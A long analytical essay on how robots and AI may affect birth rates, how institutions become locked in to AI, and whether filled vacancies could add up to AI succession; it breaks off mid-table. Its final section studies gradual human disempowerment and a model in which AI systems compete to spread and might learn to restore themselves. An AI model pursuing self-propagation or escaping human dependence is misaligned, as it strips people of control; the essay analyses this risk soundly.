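Machines that do housework might help birth rates most where women do nearly all of it. The Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin blames very low fertility in some countries on traditional roles at home changing far too slowly, according to Asia News Network's *Nobel economist links South Korea's birth rate crisis to women's housework burden*. But people may not spend the saved time on children. Household appliances, for example, helped draw American women into paid work between 1930 and 1950.

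Robots could take over some of the help that parents once expected from their children in old age, which would weaken one reason to have children. The effect is probably smaller in Japan and South Korea than in poorer countries, because pensions and public care insurance have already weakened that reason. Care robots could also free middle-aged people from looking after their parents, but most people that age are past having children.

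AI companions might keep some people from looking for a partner. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) concludes that robots may supplement care, but that nobody has shown automated companionship can adequately replace lasting human relationships. People might choose AI companions anyway, as they choose other entertainment that is easier than dating.

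*A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (2026) offers indirect evidence from Japan. Its model, which includes improvements in leisure technology and bargaining between spouses, accounts for 21.1% of the recent decade's decline in marriage and 73.1% of the decline in fertility. Reproducing a trend doesn't prove what caused it, and leisure technology covers much more than AI companions.

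### American births moved outside marriage

The first study to measure the effect of robots on births came from the United States. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, followed 741 local labour markets from 2005 to 2016. They had no count of robots in each area, so they estimated it:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs in 1990 × robots per worker in that industry nationwide)

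An area with many car workers therefore counted as highly exposed once American car makers bought robots. Because a boom or slump could affect both robot purchases and families, the researchers used robot adoption in the same industries in nine European countries as an instrument. European purchases should reflect advances in robot technology and be unrelated to American family life.

In areas with 1.9 more robots per 1,000 workers, men's income was 5.8% lower, while women's income did not clearly change. Divorce was 9% higher and cohabitation 10% higher. Births to married women fell by 12% and births to unmarried women rose by 15%. That is about 0.4 fewer births a year within marriage and 0.3 more outside it for every 100 women aged 16 to 50.

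The estimated effect on all births was zero. The margin of error included a rise or fall of roughly 7%, so the estimate does not rule out a modest effect.

Births outside marriage are still uncommon in Japan and South Korea, so the rise in such births that offset the loss in America might not happen there. In the worst case, a 12% fall without that offset would take a fertility rate of 0.8 down to 0.7. But that also assumes robots would hurt Korean men's earnings as they hurt American men's. *The impact of robots on labor demand*, which used job vacancies in South Korean cities, found that robots lowered demand for manufacturing and routine work but did not reduce overall local demand for labour.

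### Small effects in Europe and China

European results differ by country. Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz (2023), in *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries*, used a similar method on regions of six countries, with data from 1997 to 2017 for western Europe and from 2007 to 2017 for Czechia and Poland. Scaled up to one extra robot per 1,000 workers, their estimates are:

| Country | Change in total fertility rate |
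|---|---|
| Italy | −0.012 |
| Germany | −0.002 |
| France | 0.000 |
| Czechia and Poland | +0.005 |
| United Kingdom | +0.017 |

Only the Italian figure is distinguishable from zero, and only by a lenient standard. It comes almost entirely from women aged 25 to 29, some of whom may have been postponing births.

The effects in some places are larger than the national averages. In German regions with few highly educated people, an extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered the fertility rate by up to 0.016. The effect shrank as education rose, and according to the published estimates it disappears where about a third of the population has a higher education. Matysiak and colleagues suggest that educated workers are more likely to get the new jobs that automation creates. They don't think robots were the main reason births fell in rich countries after the 2008 financial crisis. They filled gaps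 in their data with estimates, which probably makes the effects look smaller than they were.

Chinese workers faced a harsher change. *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022) followed the same people from 2010 to 2016 and compared cities with more and less exposure to robots. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a typical difference between cities, cut employment by 7.5% and hourly wages by 9%. Those who kept their jobs worked 14% more hours.

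Marriage did not clearly change, and the number of children fell by only 1.2%. China's one-child policy applied for most of those years, so many couples could do little to change how many children they had. Families also spent 24% more on after-school lessons and activities. Parents may have concluded that a child would need better qualifications to compete with machines. If so, automation can discourage births by making each child more expensive to raise, even for parents whose own jobs are safe.

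All three studies are about industrial robots, which mostly replaced men in factories. Office AI could affect families differently, because many clerks are women and because the Bank of Korea's figures suggest that young people may lose out most. If AI lowers women's earnings relative to men's, Becker's theory would predict more marriages. But couples are unlikely to marry early if both partners are struggling to find a first job.

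### Why are Korean births rising?

South Korea has many robots, yet its births have risen for 27 months in a row, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). The country recorded 218,896 births in the first nine months of 2026, 14.3% more than a year earlier and the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981. The fertility rate reached 0.9 in the third quarter, compared with a low of 0.72 for all of 2023.

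Officials attribute the rise in South Korea's births mainly to an increase in marriages. Couples who had put off their weddings during the pandemic married afterwards, and the number of marriages rose for 21 months in a row (Qazinform, *S. Korea's childbirths grow at fastest pace in 15 yrs*, 2026). Marriages grew by a record 14.8% in 2024 and 8.1% in 2025. Births usually follow marriage by one or two years.

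The ministry also points to the growing number of women in their early thirties, the age at which Koreans most often have children. In Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026), Shin Kyung-ah, a sociologist at Hallym University, said such population changes called for a closer look at the data. But these changes can't explain most of the rise, because the fertility rate already adjusts for the number of women at each age, and it was still about 11% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before.

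In a 2024 government survey, 52.5% of South Koreans viewed marriage positively, up from 50.1% two years earlier. Their ideal number of children averaged 1.89, more than twice the actual fertility rate, so the low rate can't be explained simply by Koreans not wanting children.

Government support may have helped. The Korea Times' *Childbirths rise 13.6% in May* (2026) lists it among the causes, but ministry official Park Hyun-jeong said the statistics could not link the recovery directly to policy, according to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur acumula dos años de alza en natalidad* (2026).

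Part of the recovery may only be a matter of timing. Suppose every woman in a country has one child at 31, and then all women start waiting until 34. For three years nobody gives birth, and afterwards births return to their old level, although each woman still has one child. Korean data show signs of such a delay. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) compares births per 1,000 women in 2020 and 2025:

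| Age | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 25–29 | 30.6 | 21.2 |
| 30–34 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| 35–39 | 42.3 | 52.1 |

Higher birth rates among women in their late thirties added about 0.05 to the total fertility rate over those five years, but lower rates among younger women subtracted about 0.08. The women now catching up may run out of time to have as many children as they wanted.

Marriages fell 11.7% in September 2026, the second monthly decline in a row. The ministry thinks couples delayed registering because of the Chuseok holiday and because newlyweds will receive financial support from 2027. If that explanation is wrong, births could start falling again within two years.

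This recovery is evidence against a strong and immediate effect of automation on births. It is weaker evidence against a slow effect, because most people marrying now are in their thirties and found their first jobs before chatbots appeared. Most of the young Koreans whom employers have recently stopped hiring are too young to have married anyway.

### How strong could the loop be?

The evidence that ageing leads to more factory robots is fairly strong, but the evidence that robots lead to fewer births is weak and varies by country. Nobody has yet shown the two effects working together as a loop.

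Acemoglu and Restrepo linked ten points of ageing to 1.6 more robots per 1,000 industrial workers. By a rough calculation using the Italian estimate, the most negative of the European averages, that many extra robots would lower the fertility rate by about 0.019. This probably exaggerates the effect, because it treats every worker as an industrial worker.

Italy's fertility rate was around 1.35, so births would fall by 1.4%. If there were 80 older adults for every 100 middle-aged ones, that number would rise to 81.1 after about 55 years, once everyone between 21 and 55 came from the smaller generations. The original ten points of ageing would have produced roughly one more, and the next round would add about a tenth of a point, so on these figures the loop fades out.

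The loop is also limited, because it would keep driving automation only if fertility kept falling. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, a change in the balance between older and younger adults pushes firms to add robots. If fertility stayed at 0.8, that balance would eventually settle, even while the population kept shrinking.

South Korea has far more robots than Italy, so their total effect on fertility could be larger. If one Korean worker in six is in manufacturing, the country has about 170 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers. If each robot had the same effect as in Italy, they would lower fertility by 0.2 children per woman. With the German effect, the drop would be less than 0.03. Korea's fertility rate of 0.9 is 1.2 below replacement, so even the larger effect would account for only a sixth of the gap.

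Other causes appear to have larger effects, although few researchers have measured them in the same way. Goldin tries to explain through gender roles why some rich countries have settled near 1.6 children per woman while Japan, Italy and South Korea have fallen below 1.3, a difference of at least 0.3. *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* reviews research on Japan that lists the increasing time and money needed for child care among the main reasons marriage and births fell between 1970 and 2020.

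The effect of housing costs on birth rates is hard to separate from the other effects of city life. In 2025, the fertility rate was 0.63 in Seoul, where flats are expensive, and 1.09 in South Jeolla Province. The gap of 0.46 is more than twice the highest estimate of robots' effect, but Seoul also attracts students and people who put their careers first.

Automation may lower birth rates partly through these same causes, for instance by leading parents to spend more on lessons. If so, policies on housing, schooling and working hours could weaken the loop without slowing automation.

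Office AI is the main reason to doubt any of these figures, because it could affect far more young workers than factory robots did. Korean women have their first child at 33.2 on average. A graduate who was 22 and looking for work in 2025 will reach that age in 2036, so the effect of today's hiring on family size may not be clear until then.

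## Can people take the work back once institutions are built around machines?

By 2036, when researchers can begin to see how today's hiring affects Korean families, many offices will have worked with AI for a decade. If governments then want people to do more of the work again, those offices may struggle to manage without the machines, even if switching them off is easy.

Lock-in is a state in which returning to an earlier arrangement is so difficult or expensive that it is no longer practical. Most reliance on machines falls short of that. A town that stops using AI to write up its minutes can go back to typing them the next day by paying some overtime. But if nobody is left who knows the welfare rules, the town may be unable to run its welfare office by hand at any cost it can afford. The time available also matters, because people have to cope with a breakdown within hours but may have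 years to prepare for a change of policy.

### What Japan's AI plan protects

Under the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), "government operations and organizations are rebuilt on the premise of AI". The cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July, keeping this wording from the June draft. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, had complained that the public got less than a week to comment on a plan with such wide effects.

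Rebuilding an office around AI can be harder to reverse than giving its staff AI tools. A town that adds a drafting tool to an existing procedure can remove the tool and keep the procedure, but if it designs the procedure for AI from the start, there may be no version that people can carry out themselves.

The plan does include safeguards against dependence on suppliers. Ministries are to avoid relying too heavily on any one country or company, run several AI models side by side, and make sure government, defence and critical infrastructure can withstand being cut off. Officials strengthened this part between June and July, for example by adding AI models to the list of things over which Japan needs more control. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) also identified reliance on vendors and countries as the dependence to avoid. These measures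 could help a town switch from an American model to a Japanese one, but they would not help it give the work back to people.

Under other clauses, people are to keep responsibility for decisions, and schools are to offer offline learning so that pupils still acquire abilities that AI might weaken. The plan also warns against dependence on AI that leads to shallow thinking, but it treats this mainly as a matter of education and psychology. The final Japanese draft sets no minimum staffing level and does not require public offices to be able to work without AI. The adopted chapters on government use and human skills add neither requirement.

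As written, the national plan's safeguards mostly address who supplies the machines. They hardly address what happens if an institution no longer has enough people to work without the machines. The omission of manual fallbacks isn't a decision against them, because a broad plan leaves many details to later rules and the cabinet intends to revise this one every year.

### Why switching back gets harder

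The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the classic account of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because users share training, spare parts and experience. In a simplified version of his model,

value of a method = the user's own preference + r × number of earlier adopters

where r is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds.

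Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town values working by hand at 10 and working with AI at 6, and that r is 0.1. The town will work by hand until AI leads by more than 40 towns. Beyond that, AI is the better choice even for a town that would have preferred people, so the lead keeps growing. An early subsidy or a few enthusiastic mayors could therefore decide which method wins, and it may not be the one that would have served everyone best.

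The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that inferior technologies often survive this way, because somebody can usually make money by organising a switch to a much better one. That argument works well when software companies compete to supply a town, but it's less convincing here because few companies would profit from keeping a town able to manage without software.

Arthur's theory explains why everyone might settle on the same method, but not why people lose the ability to use the old one. That loss depends on several more ordinary changes inside an organisation.

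### Skills that fade and skills nobody learns

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on industrial plants and aircraft to describe how automation erodes operators' skills. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who rarely does the work gets worse at it, and failures tend to be the hardest situations to handle. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people seldom have to intervene.

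Some of the best evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without this software in the three months before AI came into routine use and the three months after.

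The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in unassisted examinations, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before AI arrived and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations, with a margin of error from 16 to 105. Marcin Romańczyk called the result a surprise and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible (Rogelberg, 2025).

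The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. It also involved only one AI system and very experienced doctors, as The Decoder noted. A decline within three months may reflect reduced attention more than lost knowledge, and attention should be easier to restore. The published figures don't show whether the doctors recovered after a longer period without AI.

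A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
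|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The small drop among experienced doctors could easily be due to chance, but a fall of about five percentage points is within the margin of error. The software hardly changed their results even while it was on, so they may not have relied on it much. The two studies are therefore compatible. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also called its findings reassuring. On current evidence, AI can weaken an unused skill, but it doesn't always.

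The results for inexperienced doctors matter more for the next generation. AI clearly helped them while they used it. Afterwards, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and examinations, these doctors did no better than at the start, despite many more months of practice. The trial had no comparison group that never used AI, so it can't show whether they would have learned more without it. But it gives no support to the hope that working with AI will by itself turn beginners into experts.

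Deskilling usually means losing an ability one already had, and *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines it that way. An organisation can also lose a skill without any of its members getting worse at it. Bainbridge noted that the people supervising early automated plants had once run them by hand, an advantage their successors would lack. If South Korean firms give junior work to software, their senior programmers may stay excellent until they retire, but the firms would then have nobody who had learned the job from the beginning.

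### Procedures, contracts and budgets

Work given to machines can become too complex for people to take back. If Saitama's program for allocating nursery places failed, ten employees who knew the rules could still do the 1,500 hours of work by hand in about a month. But suppose the city used the program's computing power to add dozens of new preferences and exceptions. Each addition might make the allocation fairer, but together they could make it impossible to do by hand.

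According to the interior ministry's slides from July 2026, the city of Toyota had planned to spend five years surveying its water pipes for leaks. With AI analysis of satellite images, it finished in about seven months and found more than three times as many leaks as earlier surveys. If the city now schedules repairs around yearly surveys, inspectors on foot will no longer be an adequate replacement for the AI analysis.

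Data formats can reduce dependence on a supplier while increasing dependence on machines. Japan is standardising municipal records so that different systems can read them, which makes it easier to change suppliers. But records designed for machines may be of little use to a clerk with a telephone and a paper form. The ministry is also asking how to turn employees' unwritten know-how into data. This could help train successors if officials keep the know-how in a form people can read, but any that exists only inside a model will be lost when the model is no longer available.

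Supplier contracts can make it harder to take the work back by adding exit fees, proprietary software and long notice periods. A government can limit these terms before it signs, and Japan's plan is strongest on this point.

A town's budget can make it hard to give work back to people even when its contracts allow it. In an invented example, a town spends 180 million yen a year on 30 posts, then switches to an AI system that costs 40 million a year. It spends the 140 million it saves on bridges and child care. To bring the staff back, the mayor would have to find that money again, probably by cutting something residents now use.

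Doctors can lose practice, firms can stop training juniors, and councils can spend savings in any country, whether or not its population is shrinking. A city with plenty of young people could still rebuild a lost department if it were willing to pay for recruitment and training, but a shrinking society may not have enough people to recruit. A town there that outbids its neighbour for a young employee leaves the neighbour with the vacancy.

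Even this limit is not absolute. METI projects a surplus of clerical workers, so a town office may be easier to restaff than a building firm or a care home, if the workers are willing to move or can work remotely. Immigration and later retirement could help too. But a government can't rely on these people to staff every institution at once, because it would be counting many of them more than once.

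### How long would it take to rebuild a town office?

Imagine a town office with 60 employees. Three retire each year, and the town uses AI to do their work instead of hiring replacements. After ten years the office has 30 employees, and the town has not dismissed anyone.

The town then decides that it wants all 60 posts back. Roughly,

years to rebuild = posts to refill ÷ (recruits per year − leavers per year) + years of training

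If two people leave each year and a recruit needs three years to learn the job, the results are:

| Recruits per year | Years until the office has 60 trained staff |
|---|---|
| 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 2 | Never |

Recruitment matters far more than the length of training. A town that can attract five people a year can undo the change, although this takes longer than the original reduction did, while a town that can attract only two cannot. These figures somewhat understate the difficulty, since more people will leave each year as the office grows.

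Hiring quickly creates a different problem, because trainees take up experienced employees' time. A town that hires 12 people a year will soon have up to 36 trainees. If each needs a fifth of an experienced colleague's time, training them occupies about seven of the 30 existing employees. The AI system would probably have to keep running while people learned to do its work. If the experienced employees had never done the work by hand, the town would need teachers from elsewhere.

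But the town may not need all 60 posts. If it mainly wants people to decide welfare claims again, and six extra employees would be enough, it could get there in about five years by hiring five recruits a year. Taking back a few important tasks is much more realistic than restoring the whole office, especially if the town chooses those tasks before the last person who knows how to do them retires.

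### The Daejeon fire

South Korea had to manage without many of its government systems in September 2025. On the 26th, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service, a state data centre in Daejeon, while workers were preparing to move batteries. The fire took about 22 hours to put out and destroyed 96 systems. Operators shut down hundreds more to protect them. Officials first counted 647 affected systems and later 709.

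The failures disrupted online government services, mobile identity cards and post office banking. Officials told residents to bring physical identity cards and apply at counters. They also extended deadlines for taxes and paperwork. Bereaved families had to contact crematoria individually because the national booking site was down. These methods were slow but kept many services going.

Restoration took much longer than a few-day emergency plan would cover. In mid-November, about seven weeks after the fire, engineers finished restoring the systems that stayed in Daejeon. The few that moved to a centre in Daegu took until around the end of the year.

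Some of the damage was permanent. G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' working files, held about 858 terabytes and had no outside copy. The government had told employees to save their work there instead of on their own computers, so the offices that followed this instruction most closely had the fewest other files to work from. Staff reconstructed what they could from emails, printed papers and files still on their computers.

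The fire shows what manual fallbacks require, although it was a failure of data storage and backup and so provides no direct evidence about AI replacing workers. South Korea still had staffed counters, physical identity cards and employees who knew the procedures. The 30-person office in the example would have faced the same queues with half the people. DigitalToday's Jin-ho Lee reported that in 2026 the country's National AI Strategy Committee approved a redesign of the national information management system, alongside a plan to embed AI across government and society. Wider use of AI could make another such failure harder to handle by hand, even though better backups should make one less likely.

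### When people did take the work back

The Henn na Hotel in Nagasaki Prefecture opened in 2015 with robots at the reception desk and in the rooms. By early 2019 it had removed more than half of its 243 robots, according to a Wall Street Journal report. A doll-like assistant in the rooms mistook snoring for a request and woke guests. Luggage robots could reach only some of the rooms. Employees had to help with check-in and repair the machines.

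Going back was easy because the robots had never completely replaced human staff. Cleaning rooms and carrying bags take little training compared with deciding a welfare claim, and employees could see at once when a robot failed. The care home where James Wright did his fieldwork returned its three robots under similar conditions. Both organisations went back while their staff still knew how to work without the machines.

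The Swedish payments company Klarna had promoted a chatbot as doing the work of hundreds of customer service agents, but in 2025 its chief executive said that cutting costs had hurt quality and that the company was recruiting people again. Klarna could draw on a large international workforce, including people working from home, while a small town that needs officials who know Japanese welfare law has far fewer candidates.

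These cases can make reversal look easier than it is, because organisations mostly get rid of machines that disappoint them. When a system works well for twenty years, nobody has a reason to test whether people could take the work back, and by then they may no longer be able to.

In the early 2010s, Toyota returned some work to people even though its machines were good. It created manual workspaces in its Japanese factories, where employees made parts such as crankshafts by hand. Managers wanted workers to understand the process well enough to improve the machines. The company still employed veterans who could teach the work, and it could afford some slower production. It also kept its automated lines, so it preserved the skill without giving up most of the savings.

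### Drills, trainees and shared staff

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control a process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Airlines face the same problem, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged them to have pilots fly manually more often. Experts quoted by The Decoder called for doctors to practise regularly without AI.

A town office could do this with little extra staff time. Suppose a claim takes 60 minutes by hand and 10 with AI. If staff handle one claim in twenty entirely by hand, the average rises to 12.5 minutes, and the town keeps 95% of the time it had saved. Staff could also compare their decisions with the AI system's to find mistakes. Drills preserve knowledge, but 30 well-practised employees still can't do the work of 60, so the town must also decide which services come first. In an outage, for example, it could repeat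 last month's welfare payments and correct them later.

Unlike drills for existing staff, keeping trainees prepares people to replace those who leave. In the example, keeping six trainees alongside the 30 employees would cut the rebuilding time from 13 years to 11. That is a small gain for six salaries, and the stronger reason to keep them is that they learn from experienced staff who will soon retire. Trainees would need to do some complete cases without AI, since otherwise the town might pay for six more people who can only supervise the software. Their jobs would also be an obvious target in the next round of budget cuts, because the office can manage without them in a normal year.

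Sharing staff is cheaper. Ten towns might jointly employ 12 people who can run essential services by hand, to send wherever a system fails. If each town has cut 30 posts, the team could replace up to 40% of the missing workers in one town. If all ten towns use the same system and it fails everywhere, the team could replace only 4% of the missing workers across the ten. Shared staff therefore work best when the towns don't share every system, but common systems are attractive because they save money.

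For most towns, it seems worth the cost to have staff regularly handle some cases by hand and to share a few specialists, and to take on trainees where the work is hard to learn and mistakes do serious harm. Japan could require this without rewriting its national plan. Ministries are still drafting the rules under which public bodies may use AI agents, and those rules could require each office to state how long it can run its essential services by hand and to test that estimate once a year.

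## Could filled vacancies add up to AI taking humanity's place?

A town office that can no longer work without machines is a local problem. If farms, courts, armies and laboratories all reached the same point, AI could end up with the roles that people have held, although nobody had pushed them out. For filled vacancies to end that way, six things would have to be true:

1. Machines fill roles that people have left empty.
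2. Machines become able to fill nearly all roles.
3. Economic output, including new inventions, no longer depends on people.
4. Institutions that no longer need people stop serving them.
5. The population keeps falling, or the people who remain lose their influence.
6. Nobody reverses the process while it is still possible.

### How far vacancies alone could go

Machines already fill some empty posts, so the first question is how far this can go. If a country has 100 posts and its fertility rate stays at 0.8, only 38 successors are available when the holders retire. Machines take the other 62 without displacing anyone. After two more generations, people hold only 6 of the 100 posts.

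This example is exaggerated because it leaves out immigrants and because a smaller country would no longer need many of the 62 posts. Still, within about a century, people could hold only a small minority of roles without anyone having lost a job to a machine.

However, vacancies can't account for the last six posts, because six people still want them and an employer would have to turn those people away to use machines instead. Complete succession therefore requires some displacement, unless people stop wanting the roles. Whether people still run the country also depends on which posts the six hold. They probably don't if the six are waiters, but they may if the six are ministers, judges and owners.

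### Could machines do nearly everything?

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses an estimate of about 10,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. Its main scenario has a billion by 2050, alongside 9.66 billion people. The 2050 figure comes from the bank Morgan Stanley, and the growth path follows the bank's projection for the United States, in which 87% of the growth comes after 2040. Slow sales in the early 2030s would therefore be only weak evidence against the forecast.

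Robots could outnumber people without holding political power or displacing anyone, as Zaccone and colleagues stress. The world already has about 1.7 billion cars, lorries and buses, and their number gives them no political power.

Robots are still seriously limited, especially in fine handwork and personal care. Office software is developing faster. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on how AI could weaken ordinary people's bargaining power, Drago and Laine (2025) expect it to transform white-collar firms first. In their account, a company begins by hiring fewer juniors. As the remaining juniors are promoted or leave, AI takes over their level and then the one above, until only the executives are left. Regulation, unions or high costs could slow this.

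The fall in hiring of young Koreans resembles the beginning of that process. But it also casts doubt on the idea that machines will mainly go where jobs are vacant. AI is most capable at clerical work, where Japan expects too many workers, while it expects too few in construction and care. AI may move into office jobs that people already hold well before robots can fill the vacancies on building sites.

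The limits of today's robots and AI are a good reason to expect a long delay. They are a weaker reason to think that some roles will always need people, because worker shortages encourage inventors to work on those limits.

### When would output stop depending on people?

An economy needs people for as long as they have to build and repair its machines. Zaccone and colleagues offer a way to define the point at which this would end. In simplified form,

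P = r / d

where r is the number of new robots that each working robot helps to produce in a year, and d is the share of robots that wear out in a year. Their full version also lets productivity change as the number of robots grows.

As an invented example, suppose 100 robots help to produce 8 new ones a year while 10 wear out. P is then 0.8, and the stock shrinks unless factories run by people make up the difference. If the 100 robots help to produce 12, P is 1.2 and the stock can grow by itself. People organise the factories that make today's humanoids, and there are no production data to estimate r from.

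Long-term growth also depends on new ideas. The Stanford economist Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens to living standards if people are the source of ideas and their number keeps falling. In his simplest model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the population. If productivity growth starts at 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, growth is 1% in the first year, 0.99% in the second, about 0.98% in the third, and so on. These ever smaller gains add up to a limit:

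log(final productivity / today's productivity) = g / η

where log is the natural logarithm, g is initial productivity growth and η is the rate of population decline. With 1% for both, the right side is 1, and income per person ends up about 2.7 times as high as today. After that, it stops growing while the population continues to disappear. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

The gain is smaller if ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, as research on productivity suggests. The table shows final income per person as a multiple of today's, assuming growth starts at 1%. The lower row matches Jones's published results, and the upper row follows from his formulas.

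| Population decline per year | Ideas as easy to find as now | Ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.4 | 1.9 to 2.4 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1.6 to 1.9 |

Stagnation would arrive slowly. If the population shrank by 1% a year and ideas were as easy to find as now, half of the total gain would take about 97 years. Jones gives a figure of around 250 years, but his formula produces that result for a decline of 0.5%. He also notes that these results are not a forecast, and that AI could keep living standards rising while the population falls.

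If AI does research, the number of people in the model gives way to the total research effort of people and machines:

growth of knowledge = α × S^λ / A^β

Here S is research effort, A is existing knowledge, and α is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Growth can continue without any human researchers if machines increase S quickly enough.

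*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) used this equation to estimate that productivity could rise about fiftyfold in the decade after AI's research effort matches that of humans. That would equal more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. By a rough calculation, research effort would have to grow about fivefold every year for ten years to produce this rise. The estimate also assumes that experiments, factories and regulators don't slow AI researchers down, so it is better read as an upper range than a central estimate.

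In a simulation in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), researchers combined more distant ideas as AI took on more of their tasks, up to about 80% of the total. Beyond that, they increasingly turned to ideas close to existing ones. Knowledge kept growing faster in one version of the simulation, but in another, further automation eventually slowed its growth. If the second version is closer to the truth, laboratories would have a practical reason to keep people involved.

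If AI supplied new ideas, it would solve Jones's problem but also greatly weaken an economic argument for having more people. In his model, each child benefits strangers because some children grow up to have ideas that everyone can use, which gives governments a reason to support births.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose control of an economy that no longer needed them. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture through many small replacements, without a seizure of power. It could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

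People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's labour and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to workers. Workers spend their wages, so companies have a reason to make what workers want. If AI does the work and nothing replaces the wages, companies will look for other customers, such as firms that need data centres. People may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which would make AI more likely to take it over.

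Governments have had a reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as places where investment in education and the rule of law helped produce democracy about two generations later. Governments also depend on police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might obey it.

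Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat much of what circulates, a harmful idea can survive without healthy believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

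Problems in the economy can spread to politics, even though a healthy state might correct a failing economy and voters might correct the state. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and replace more workers. Nobody has to intend the final result, because each company, ministry and household may only be choosing the cheaper or more convenient option.

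Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every household an income. Families can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. If the government cuts the payments, they can't put pressure on it by refusing to work, because it doesn't need their labour. Redistribution would still be far better than poverty, but it would make fair elections and independent courts more important.

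### What oil states can and can't tell us

Drago and Laine make a similar argument about the motives of governments and large companies. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who holds power by voting or threatening revolt. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason and could weaken the second. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil or minerals and neglect their citizens.

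Oil states are the closest thing to a test, and their results differ widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than US$8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 by 2010. Political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted by Drago and Laine, attribute such differences to whether rulers felt threatened enough to buy support with public services.

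Norway, which was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, did better still. Its oil fund is now worth more than US$300,000 per resident. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for Japan and South Korea, which are already democracies.

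The comparison is imperfect, though, because no country has ever been able to manage entirely without its people. Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, so it still relies on its workers, and even Equatorial Guinea needs people to staff its security forces. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and autonomous weapons to make revolts less threatening, which would make Oman's path less likely. Oil states support the claim that governments neglect people they don't need, but they also suggest that good institutions can prevent this neglect for a long time.

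Even machines that depend on people may not serve them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a model in which families of AI systems compete to spread, much as species do. In the model, a system that helps people gives up resources it could have used to copy itself. It benefits only if people reward that specific system, for instance by restoring it first after a failure that stops many systems at once.

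This works only if people can tell which systems help them and the systems can't restore themselves. Over time, AI systems may learn to restore themselves, and people may stop checking which ones help, since everyone benefits when someone else checks. In the model, some helpful behaviour can also survive without being enough to prevent human decline. But as long as AI can't restore itself, it can't drive the human population to zero, because its own numbers fall as the human population does.

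Companies and governments decide which AI systems spread today, so natural selection is at most a loose description of how they spread. The model is still a reason to keep humans doing repair and recovery work, even where machines could do it more cheaply.

### Three different outcomes

Discussions of AI succession often run together outcomes that have little in common:

| Outcome | How many people | Who decides | What it takes |
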